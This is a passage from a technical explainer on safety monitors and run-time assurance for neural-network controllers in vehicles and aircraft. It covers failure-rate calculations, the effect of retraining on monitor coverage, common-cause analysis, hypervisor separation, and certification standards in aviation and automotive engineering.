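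False alarms need a separate calculation, because a monitor can catch every error and still stop the system needlessly. The rate of false alarms is at most M₂ + F₂ × P₂, where P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, F₂ is how often it would raise false alarms if it were, and M₂ covers the shared parts. If false alarms are dangerous and nobody knows F₂, P₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, but 1 in 1,000 may be enough if tests show that F₂ is around 1 in 1,000. Obstacle monitors that brake for snowflakes are imperfect by design, so developers have to measure their false-alarm rate directly.

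A false alarm endangered American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 was specified to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered the reset as specified. This blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

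### Uncertainty about the numbers

The product rule assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and evidence about one can change beliefs about the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, where they study a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

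Littlewood and Rushby propose making C large enough to account for the dependence. They admit that this may be too crude for systems with extreme safety targets, because C then dominates the result. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are related. The assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for p_B, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

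There remains a 15 per cent chance that the assessor is wrong, and this rule does not cover how bad the system might be in that case. It therefore does not give an overall probability of failure.

Evidence for p_B is also scarce. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing it and that their 1 in 100 was a deliberately cautious guess. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating records of similar earlier systems. By the 3/n rule, supporting a figure of 1 in 100 would require about 300 comparable monitors that had all run long enough to reveal any faults and had revealed none. Few developers of checking channels for neural networks could collect that many records.

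### More training can weaken a monitor

Developers often retrain a network without changing its monitor. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to test whether a monitor that catches, say, 75 per cent of a network's dangerous errors will catch the same share of the retrained network's dangerous errors.

Their network drove the car directly from sensor inputs. They saved five versions of it, C1 to C5, as training progressed. The monitor had its own LiDAR and used conventional software to track objects and brake in an emergency. The researchers tested each version on 2,400 trips, which covered 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations at each level.

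The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trip with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so that it faced the same dangerous situation. The *coverage* is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

The table compares C2 with C5, the most trained version.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 | Same, C5 | Coverage, C2 | Coverage, C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 | Same, C5 |
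|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 was safer than C2 at every traffic level without the monitor, but more dangerous at every level with it. In the worst case, with twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 when neither was monitored and 18 per cent more often when both were. Combining C5's crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have underestimated the crash rate of the monitored C5 by 39 per cent on average.

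For example, suppose a network would cause twelve crashes without a monitor, and the monitor can prevent ten of them. Training removes eight of those ten but adds one that the monitor cannot prevent. Without the monitor, the network would now cause five crashes instead of twelve, but with the monitor, the car crashes three times instead of two. Lower coverage alone is harmless if training only removes errors, but the car becomes more dangerous when training also introduces new errors that the monitor misses.

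Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even the best network crashed about once every three kilometres, so it was far from a finished product. They also trained only one series of networks, and in their setup needless braking by the monitor could not cause accidents. The monitored car was still safer with C5 than with C1, so training helped overall.

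They conclude that developers have to reassess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. The claim that a checking channel makes it unnecessary to repeat the safety work after retraining still holds for a braking rule with a proof that covers every possible command, because the proof does not depend on which commands the network tends to propose. If a monitor catches only some kinds of error, developers have to measure its coverage again, since retraining can change which errors the network makes. The same applies to a verified monitor whose property covers only some dangers.

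Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a network on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It might, because the network could learn to avoid only the errors that set off an alarm. The rover network described earlier improved when it was retrained this way, but its switch rejected every unrecoverable command, so in the model there were no errors for the switch to miss.

### Finding what the channels share

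The terms C and M are small only if the two channels share very little. Developers look for shared causes with a *common-cause analysis*. They list everything each channel needs to work, including data and tools, and mark whatever appears on both lists. For each shared item, they remove the sharing, show that its failure would leave the system safe, or estimate its failure rate and add it to M. With a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single shared part that fails dangerously once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) has ten times the allowed failure rate.

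In the steering car, the camera and the speed sensor are separate, but both channels may run on the same battery. Both may also read the distance between the axles from the same configuration file. A wrong number in that file could cause errors in both the network's software and the checking program.

| Shared item | How it can defeat both channels | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Both calculate from the same wrong measurement | A different type of sensor for the checking channel |
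| Power | A drop in voltage resets both computers | Separate supplies, or brakes that engage when power fails |
| Clock | A slow clock makes late results look punctual | A watchdog timer with its own clock |
| Memory | The network's software overwrites the monitor's data or delays its access | Hardware-enforced partitions and reserved access time |
| Libraries and compiler | One bug appears in both programs | Different tools, or verified ones |
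| Specification | Both channels meet the same wrong requirement | A check derived from the vehicle's safety goals |

Littlewood and Rushby mention two related techniques. *Common-mode analysis* tests whether failures that the safety argument treats as independent really are. *Zonal safety analysis* examines the vehicle one compartment at a time to find what a local event, such as a fire or a leak, could damage together. It can reveal dangers that wiring diagrams don't show, such as both channels' cables running through the same duct. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

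Channels can share assumptions, which are harder to find than shared cables. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one whose self-checks showed better health sent the commands. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both control computers had failed.

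The independent measurement was useless because the warning depended on the same mistaken idea of which computers were healthy. Littlewood and Rushby classify the incident as essentially a common-cause failure. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier. They also recommend taking monitored properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, instead of from the requirements of the component being monitored. Software usually meets its requirements, and the mistake is often in the requirements themselves.

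### Separating the channels on one chip

Running the network and the monitor on separate computers removes many shared causes of failure, but adds weight, cost and power consumption. A compromise is to run both on one computer with a *hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides the computer into virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and can use only the processor cores, memory and devices that the hypervisor assigns to it.

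In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues proposed running the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another. Only the second virtual machine can access the actuators. Only that machine and the hypervisor would need certification, and the network's virtual machine could crash or be taken over by an attacker without making the system unsafe.

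Nesti and colleagues later built this for their pendulum and rover, using a hypervisor called CLARE. Besides dividing the memory, CLARE divides the processor's cache and reserves memory bandwidth, so heavy work on one side delays the other less. Three of the paper's authors have financial ties to Accelerat, which makes CLARE.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system for the network | Linux | Linux |
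| Operating system for the monitor | Small real-time system | Reduced Linux |
| Processor cores, network and monitor | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Fallback | Conventional balancing controller | Speed limits, then a full stop |
| Time allowed per control cycle | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Measured time | 0.29 to 3.98 ms | Within the limit in 3,000 runs |

The pendulum's monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into one number. The fallback should be able to restore balance while this number is below 1. The monitor switches to the fallback when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network only after the number drops below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pole, the monitor switched to the fallback, the fallback steadied the pole, and the network took over again.

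Calculating this number took less than 0.4 microseconds and the switching logic took at most 3.1, while the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. The longest complete exchange with the network finished only 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond limit, in 10,000 samples covering 40 seconds of operation. Longer use would probably produce some late results, but the monitor also checks for these, so they should reduce performance, not safety.

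The design's monitor tests the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, so a bad command could in principle carry the pole past recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their safety argument. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

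The rover drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its monitor uses LiDAR distances to define three zones around the rover. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. At the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover travels 10 centimetres in that time.

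In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the speeds that the network commanded. The rover weaved towards the walls, but the monitor limited its speed, and the rover reached the end without a collision or a full stop. This is good evidence that the speed limits work but weak evidence for the isolation, because the attacker never tried to break out of the network's virtual machine.

Communication between the two sides added little delay. More than 99 per cent of 10,000 round trips took 10 microseconds or less. The bigger drawbacks were the computing resources and engineering effort required. The rover's monitor needed half the processor cores, and the researchers had to divide the network and USB ports between the two sides and revise that division several times. They have not yet measured the extra power consumption.

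A common-cause analysis of the rover would still find many ways for both channels to fail together. Both use the same chip and hypervisor, and both run Linux and the robotics software ROS2, so one bug could affect both. They also share LiDAR data. A program on the monitor's side reduces each scan to three distances, which both the monitor and the network use. If that program misses an obstacle, the network steers towards it and the monitor accepts the command.

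Some of this sharing follows from the choice of sensor. Biondi and colleagues had planned to connect advanced sensors only to the network's side, because the software for these sensors usually exists only for systems like Linux. Nesti and colleagues wanted the monitor to have the LiDAR, so they ran Linux on the monitor's side too. The pendulum needed only two simple angle sensors, and its monitor could run on a small real-time system with a quarter of the processor cores.

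## Certification in aviation

Before a new aircraft system can carry passengers, its maker must convince a regulator that it is safe enough. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The evidence includes a common-cause analysis. The regulator expects more evidence for parts that could do more harm, so the arrangement of the channels affects the amount of certification work as well as safety.

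### From hazard to evidence

Applicants usually follow ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems from the engineering society SAE International. Suppose a company wants approval for a passenger aircraft that taxis itself using a camera and a neural network. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. **Hazard assessment.** The company lists the ways each function can fail. The steering can stop, or it can turn the aircraft the wrong way without warning.
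2. **Failure condition.** It rates the effect of each failure. Say that losing the steering is major, because the aircraft can still brake, and that wrong steering at high speed is catastrophic.
3. **Assurance level.** The worst rating sets the level of the function, which here is A.
4. **Architecture.** The company chooses an arrangement of channels, here a monitor that hands over to the brakes.
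5. **Allocation.** It divides the design into *items*, which are pieces of software or hardware, and gives each item its own level.
6. **Evidence.** It develops and tests each item as the item's level requires, following DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, and then tests the assembled system.

The table shows the usual scheme for large aeroplanes. Small aircraft have looser targets.

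| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

For step 4, regulators also publish guidance on fail-safe design that lists eleven techniques, including redundancy, warnings and tolerance of errors. Fenn and colleagues note that a design usually needs at least two of them.

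### A Level A monitor and a Level C network

The taxiing network would need Level A if it had no monitor. With a monitor, wrong steering causes an accident only if the network makes an error and the monitor misses it. ARP4754 therefore lets the company apply the strictest requirements to the monitor, which is simple enough to meet them. In the typical allocation that Fenn and colleagues describe, the monitor has Level A and the complicated function it checks has Level C. A backup that takes over from that function also needs Level A.

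They describe revision A of the guideline. The current revision, B, keeps this approach. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying it, but this advice has no regulatory force.

For a backup without a monitor, revision A allows the main function to be at Level A and the backup at Level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels for a neural network, so that the backup has the higher one. The network would still have to detect its own failures, which few networks can do.

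They give three conditions for lowering a network's level when the monitor, switch and fallback are at Level A:

- The network must still reach at least Level C, and the company may take credit for the architecture only once.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

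The rule about taking credit once prevents a company from counting the same kind of protection at two stages of the design. For example, a company might use a separate Level A system that brakes the aircraft near the edge of the runway to lower the whole steering system from Level A to Level C. It could not then add a monitor inside the steering system to lower the network from Level C to Level D.

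Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the monitor could satisfy the third condition, but doubt that anyone can satisfy the other two for a neural network. The company has no agreed way to show that a network has reached Level C. Whether a monitor can detect every failure depends on what it measures. A detector of unfamiliar images will miss some errors, but a monitor that measures the aircraft's distance from the centreline can catch wrong steering whatever its cause, if the position is accurate and there is time to stop. However, the monitor that Asaadi and colleagues tested detected 99 per cent of excursions under an overcast sky, so it would not meet a condition that requires detecting every failure.

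Weak evidence can also enter a Level A monitor through the limits it enforces. Fenn and colleagues point out that the monitor may have to switch away from the network in conditions where the network performs badly, and that the network's developers identify those conditions during work at a lower level of rigour. Suppose their tests suggest the network is reliable down to a visibility of 800 metres, but the true limit is 1,200 metres. Even a flawless Level A monitor will then enforce the wrong limit. A limit based on the aircraft's position and braking distance avoids this problem because it does not depend on the network's performance.

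The company must also meet the numerical target. It can allow the monitor to miss some errors only if it knows how rarely the network errs, and there is no broadly accepted way to determine that. If the company cannot defend any figure, the cautious assumption is that the network may be wrong at any moment, so the monitor and brakes must meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour by themselves. This undermines another assumption behind the usual allocation, that a monitor costs far less to develop than the function it checks.

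### A standard for run-time assurance

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. ASTM lists it as active and includes it in its 2026 collection.

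The standard calls the unassured part the *complex function* and surrounds it with four assured components:

- The *input manager* checks incoming data before the other components use it. For example, it rejects a compass reading outside 0 to 360 degrees, and it compares measurements with each other using known models of how the aircraft behaves.
- The *safety monitor* watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
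- The *recovery function* is the fallback. There may be several.
- The *switch* passes on exactly one output at a time, and only the monitor may choose which.

The designer sets two limits. The recovery function takes over at the inner limit, called the *trigger threshold*. If the system crosses the outer limit, called the *predefined bounds*, run-time assurance has failed. Suppose the taxiing aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline, can drift sideways at 0.25 metres per second, and takes 4 seconds to stop after the measurement. It could drift 1 metre in that time, so the trigger threshold can be at most 1 metre from the centreline. The standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

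They must also calculate the *coverage*, which is the set of operating conditions in which run-time assurance works. Let D_M,j be the conditions in which monitor j can be relied on to detect misbehaviour, and D_R,i those in which recovery function i can keep the aircraft safe. The coverage is

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R,i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M,j}\Big)$$

At least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work under every operating condition. Suppose the GPS monitor works everywhere except beside tall buildings, the line detector works wherever the markings are visible, and braking keeps the aircraft on the runway at up to 10 metres per second. Taxiing beside a building at 8 metres per second is covered if the markings are visible. Taxiing at 12 metres per second is not covered anywhere, even with both monitors working, so the designer must develop another recovery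 function or forbid that speed.

A designer needs evidence for each set in the formula. For a monitor that must detect missed pedestrians, nobody may be able to define the boundaries of D_M, and the standard leaves that problem to the designer.

The standard also requires that switching not cause harmful jolts, that the recovery function have an output ready when the monitor selects it, and that the system detect and handle failures of its own components. It recommends, but does not require, that the system have an acceptable false-alarm rate and avoid switching rapidly back and forth. It also advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

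#### How much assurance must the network have?

F3269 sets no minimum level for the complex function. One of its aims is to permit functions that lack the usual aviation evidence, such as car components with long service histories or products whose source code is unavailable. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the four surrounding components must meet the level the function requires. A Level A function therefore needs Level A components, regardless of the evidence for the network.

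This conflicts with the first condition from Fenn and colleagues, which requires at least Level C for the network. The conflict matters most for a large passenger aircraft, where the stricter rule probably applies because ARP4754 governs the allocation. It matters less for an aircraft that flies over empty land with nobody aboard, because the hazard is smaller. One of the standard's examples is a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting a compromise, in which designers take partial credit for any assurance the complex function already has.

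The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the monitor's coverage holds for any network. If the coverage was measured with only one network, an upgrade can invalidate the figure, as happened in the driving experiments by Terrosi and colleagues.

#### Recognition by regulators

FAA staff helped write the revised standard. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, contributed an example of an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls.

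ASTM acknowledged in the 2021 edition of F3269 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have formally accepted the standard since then as a way of meeting its rules, and helping to write a standard does not count as accepting it. An applicant would therefore have to agree on its use with the regulator for each project.

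### The draft standard for the network

A company that wants to use a neural network at Level C needs evidence about the network itself. Existing software standards cannot provide this evidence because they rely on tracing code to requirements. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been working on this since 2019. Its draft standard is ARP6983 in the SAE series and ED-324 in the EUROCAE series.

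SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, summarises the seventh draft of a new standard. The central concept is the *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. The new standard applies inside the constituent, and conventional guidelines apply to the system around it. The developer sets the constituent's boundary. If the constituent includes the software that crops camera images, a Level A monitor should not rely on those cropped images.

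The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. That excludes the autopilot in Vukas's example and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Information security and human factors are also out of scope. The highest permitted level is C.

The limit makes the architecture decisive for more critical functions, as the table shows.

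| Level of the function | Network without a monitor | Network with an independent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outside the draft | Possible, with the network at Level C |
| B | Outside the draft | Possible, with the network at Level C |
| C or D | Within the draft | Within the draft |

For a Level A function, the network must be at exactly Level C, because Fenn and colleagues require at least Level C and the draft allows at most Level C. The applicant also has to satisfy the other conditions for lowering the level, so under the standard, only companies that can build a nearly complete monitor could use networks in critical functions.

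This depends on how the final text defines the limit. The presentation states it as an *item* level, which the applicant assigns after choosing the architecture. But the same sentence says that level results from the hazard assessment, which rates functions and comes before the architecture. If the committee applied the limit to functions instead of items, adding a monitor would not allow a network to be used in a Level A or Level B function.

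The draft also treats safety in machine learning as meeting agreed performance thresholds. If the threshold for a network that detects aircraft is 99 per cent, a network that meets it can still miss 1 aircraft in 100. The rest of the system has to cope with those misses, so a check can be worth having even when the network's assurance level does not need to be reduced.

#### Has the standard appeared?

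Work on the standard has been slow. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September. The committee planned another SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, lists ED-324 among the standards under development. The report covers the previous year, so ED-324 could have been published after that period, but neither EUROCAE nor SAE appears to have announced this. A second issue of the standard is expected to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE also lists a draft report on how reinforcement learning relates to the standard, with a target date of June 2027.

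### What EASA has proposed

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by the role of the human user. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is *advanced automation*, with little or no human intervention during operation.

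Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. It divides its guidelines into trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and *AI safety risk mitigation*. Safety assessment is part of trustworthiness analysis, and the management of failures is part of human factors. The paper gives applicants far more detail about developing a network than about protecting a system from one. About 38 of its 283 pages deal with assurance of the learning process, and about two with safety risk mitigation. The paper isn't binding, though EASA can refer to it in a certification project.

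In November 2025 EASA took a step towards rules by publishing a *notice of proposed amendment*, NPA 2025-07. The agency describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the notice covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

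In its conference paper, EASA wants authorities to ask how an operator will notice declining performance, incidents, cyber threats and *data drift* (a gradual change in the inputs away from those in training) after a system enters service. This *operational monitoring* complements a checking channel but cannot replace it. If airports install a new kind of runway light, records from many flights may show that a network has begun to miss lights more often, but a checking channel has to deal with each miss before the aircraft reacts to it.

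When a human serves as the fallback, EASA expects developers to plan for alerts, override, recovery and training, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who has supervised a faultless taxiing system for months may need several seconds to understand an alarm. At 10 metres per second, the aircraft travels 30 metres in three seconds.

The paper also applies the logic of a checking channel to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This principle resembles the lower level for a monitored network, but it is easier to apply to an engineer's report, which can wait for a thorough check, than to a steering command.

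EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). At Level 3, the human may be at a remote location or not present at all. With nobody in the cockpit to take the controls, the fallback probably has to be another system on the aircraft.

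### The FAA's position

The FAA published its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency acknowledged that the aviation industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap sets out principles and priorities for finding one. An FAA presentation (2024) lists the principles, which include using existing regulations as far as possible, proceeding in small steps and drawing on industry standards. The delay to ARP6983 therefore affects American applicants as well as European ones.

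Government-sponsored research has gone further than the draft standard. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) studies a Level A system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with the runway. Its safety argument uses *overarching properties*. Under this approach, the applicant argues that a system has a few broad properties, such as doing what its users need and having no harmful extra behaviour, instead of showing that the applicant completed a fixed list of activities. This could eventually offer a route to certification above Level C, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Another report from the summer, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

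### The search for a first approval

The best-known candidate for approval is PilotEye, a system for light aircraft from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne. Its neural network searches camera images for other aircraft and drones, including those that do not broadcast their positions. Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 and that EASA was reviewing the system at the same time.

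The expected approval date has moved repeatedly. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was aiming for approval that year. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) later gave early 2025 as the expected date. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that approval should come by the end of the year.

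That October, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Regulators do not appear to have approved PilotEye since. The defence company Destinus later bought Daedalean. According to Aerospace Testing International, Daedalean will continue its civil work.

PilotEye advises a pilot who still flies the aircraft, so the pilot can check its reports and act as a fallback. If PilotEye reports another aircraft, the pilot can look for it and decide whether to turn. If PilotEye misses one, the pilot has no report to check and may have to rely on ordinary visual scanning alone if the other aircraft does not broadcast its position.

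The developers are seeking approval at Level C, the highest level in the draft standard, so they do not need a monitor to lower the network's level. Approval would show that regulators can accept evidence about a neural network at Level C, but not whether they would accept a Level C network in a Level A function if a monitor checked its outputs.

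## Certification in road vehicles, railways and industrial machinery

Carmakers, like aircraft makers, can develop a monitor more rigorously than the function it checks. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, while in Europe an authority approves each new type under common regulations. In both places, engineers usually base the safety evidence on a group of international standards, which differ in how much credit they allow for a checking channel.

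### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (December 2018), is the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Ratings run from ASIL A to ASIL D, and anything below A needs only ordinary quality management (QM). A car suddenly steering the wrong way at motorway speed would be rated ASIL D, because it can kill, people drive on motorways every day, and few drivers could correct it in time.

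*ASIL decomposition* lets the developer replace one requirement with two redundant ones. An ASIL D requirement can become one at C and one at A, two at B, or one at D and one at QM. The developer must assign them to sufficiently independent parts of the design, each able to meet the original requirement by itself.

For the steering car, the original requirement might be that the steering never causes a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s². The table shows one way to split it. The letter in brackets is the level of the original requirement.

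| Part of the car | Requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Network and its software | Request no wheel angle that would exceed the limit | QM(D) |
| Speed sensor, checking program, switch and brakes | Block any such angle and stop the car | ASIL D(D) |

Placing the network at ASIL A or B would lower the level required of the checking channel, but the network would then need evidence from ISO 26262's software methods, which assume that developers can trace requirements to code. The split in the table avoids this problem by requiring only ordinary quality management for the network, whereas the aviation rule keeps a monitored network at Level C or above. The checking channel must then meet ASIL D in full. Decomposition also leaves the hardware target unchanged. For ASIL D, the usual limit for the whole arrangement is one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

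Many perception requirements cannot be split, because each part must meet the original requirement by itself. A small program can enforce a limit on sideways acceleration without the network, but it cannot enforce "never hit a pedestrian" because it would have to find the pedestrians itself. If the checking channel can detect only large obstacles in clear air, the developer can split only the part of the requirement that covers those cases, and the network must meet the rest at ASIL D.

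To show independence, the developer carries out a common-cause analysis and looks for failures that could spread from one part to the other. In the steering car, the shared configuration file is a common cause. Suppose it gives the distance between the axles as 5.4 metres instead of 2.7. The network's software uses this distance to convert the curve of the road into a wheel angle. In a bend that should produce 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, it requests about twice the correct angle, which would produce 6 m/s². The checking program divides by the same wrong distance, calculates 3 m/s² and accepts the angle. The developer would have to give each part its own source for the distance or protect the shared file with measures that meet ASIL D.

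### Wrong outputs without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards from *malfunctioning behaviour*, in which a system fails or departs from its design intent. It addresses two causes, random hardware failures and systematic faults such as programming mistakes. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

A learned-function error, such as classifying a white lorry as sky, fits this model badly, because nothing is broken and the software matches its design. Even if the unsuitable training data counts as a systematic fault, the standard's main defence against such faults is to compare the product with a detailed specification, and nobody has a specification of what a lorry looks like in every possible image.

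ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers this gap. It addresses the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The developer looks for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Remedies include improving the function, restricting where it operates, or adding a monitor. The developer then tests the known dangerous scenarios and searches for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a preset acceptance criterion.

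ISO 21448 doesn't specify how much credit a developer can claim for a monitor. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in low sun once in 1,000 hours, and tests in low sun show that the monitor catches nine of every ten such misses. The developer can then claim one unhandled miss in 10,000 hours and compare that rate with the acceptance criterion. The claim doesn't extend to fog, where the monitor may catch far fewer misses.

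ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both of these standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and hardware faults. The developer has to argue that the AI is safe enough for its role, with evidence about the training data, the design, the tests and the monitoring of cars in service. Redundancy and monitors can support the argument, but the document has no equivalent of the ASIL rules that allow a lower level for the network when a monitor is added. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO issues when a field needs guidance before a full standard is ready.

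UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case, but lets the maker choose the technology. A maker that claimed its checking channel blocks every dangerous steering angle would have to support the claim and choose measurements that could disprove it once the cars were in use. If the cars' records later showed that a dangerous angle had reached the wheels, the maker would have to correct the claim or the design.

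### A learned driver with a conventional stack beside it

According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, DRIVE AV, the software behind the Mercedes-Benz driver-assistance system MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, uses a design of this kind with two *stacks*, or chains of software from sensing to planning. An end-to-end AI stack does the main driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails.

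According to CBT News, Mercedes-Benz launched the system in China with the electric CLA at the end of 2025. In October 2026, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it had also launched in North America, and that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich would get it at the end of the year. It can follow a whole navigation route through a city, handling turns, lane changes and traffic lights. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout and acts as a further check on both stacks.

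A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows how the stacks fit together in the company's general design, which resembles a monitor with backup. The car's controls receive either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. The diagram also includes safety guardrails, a signal for "anomalies and uncertainty", and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning.

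Public accounts of the switch differ. TechInformed (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when it isn't very confident. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the one from the AI. The difference matters because a switch that relied on confidence alone would miss errors the network makes with high confidence. Guardrails that test the plan itself could catch some of these errors.

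NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its newer Halos operating system as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. But a braking rule depends on perception to locate pedestrians. The same layer contains "world model perception", and NVIDIA does not explain whether that perception uses neural networks or how much its inputs overlap with the learned driver's. Mercedes-Benz lists ten cameras among the car's sensors but does not say which stack uses them.

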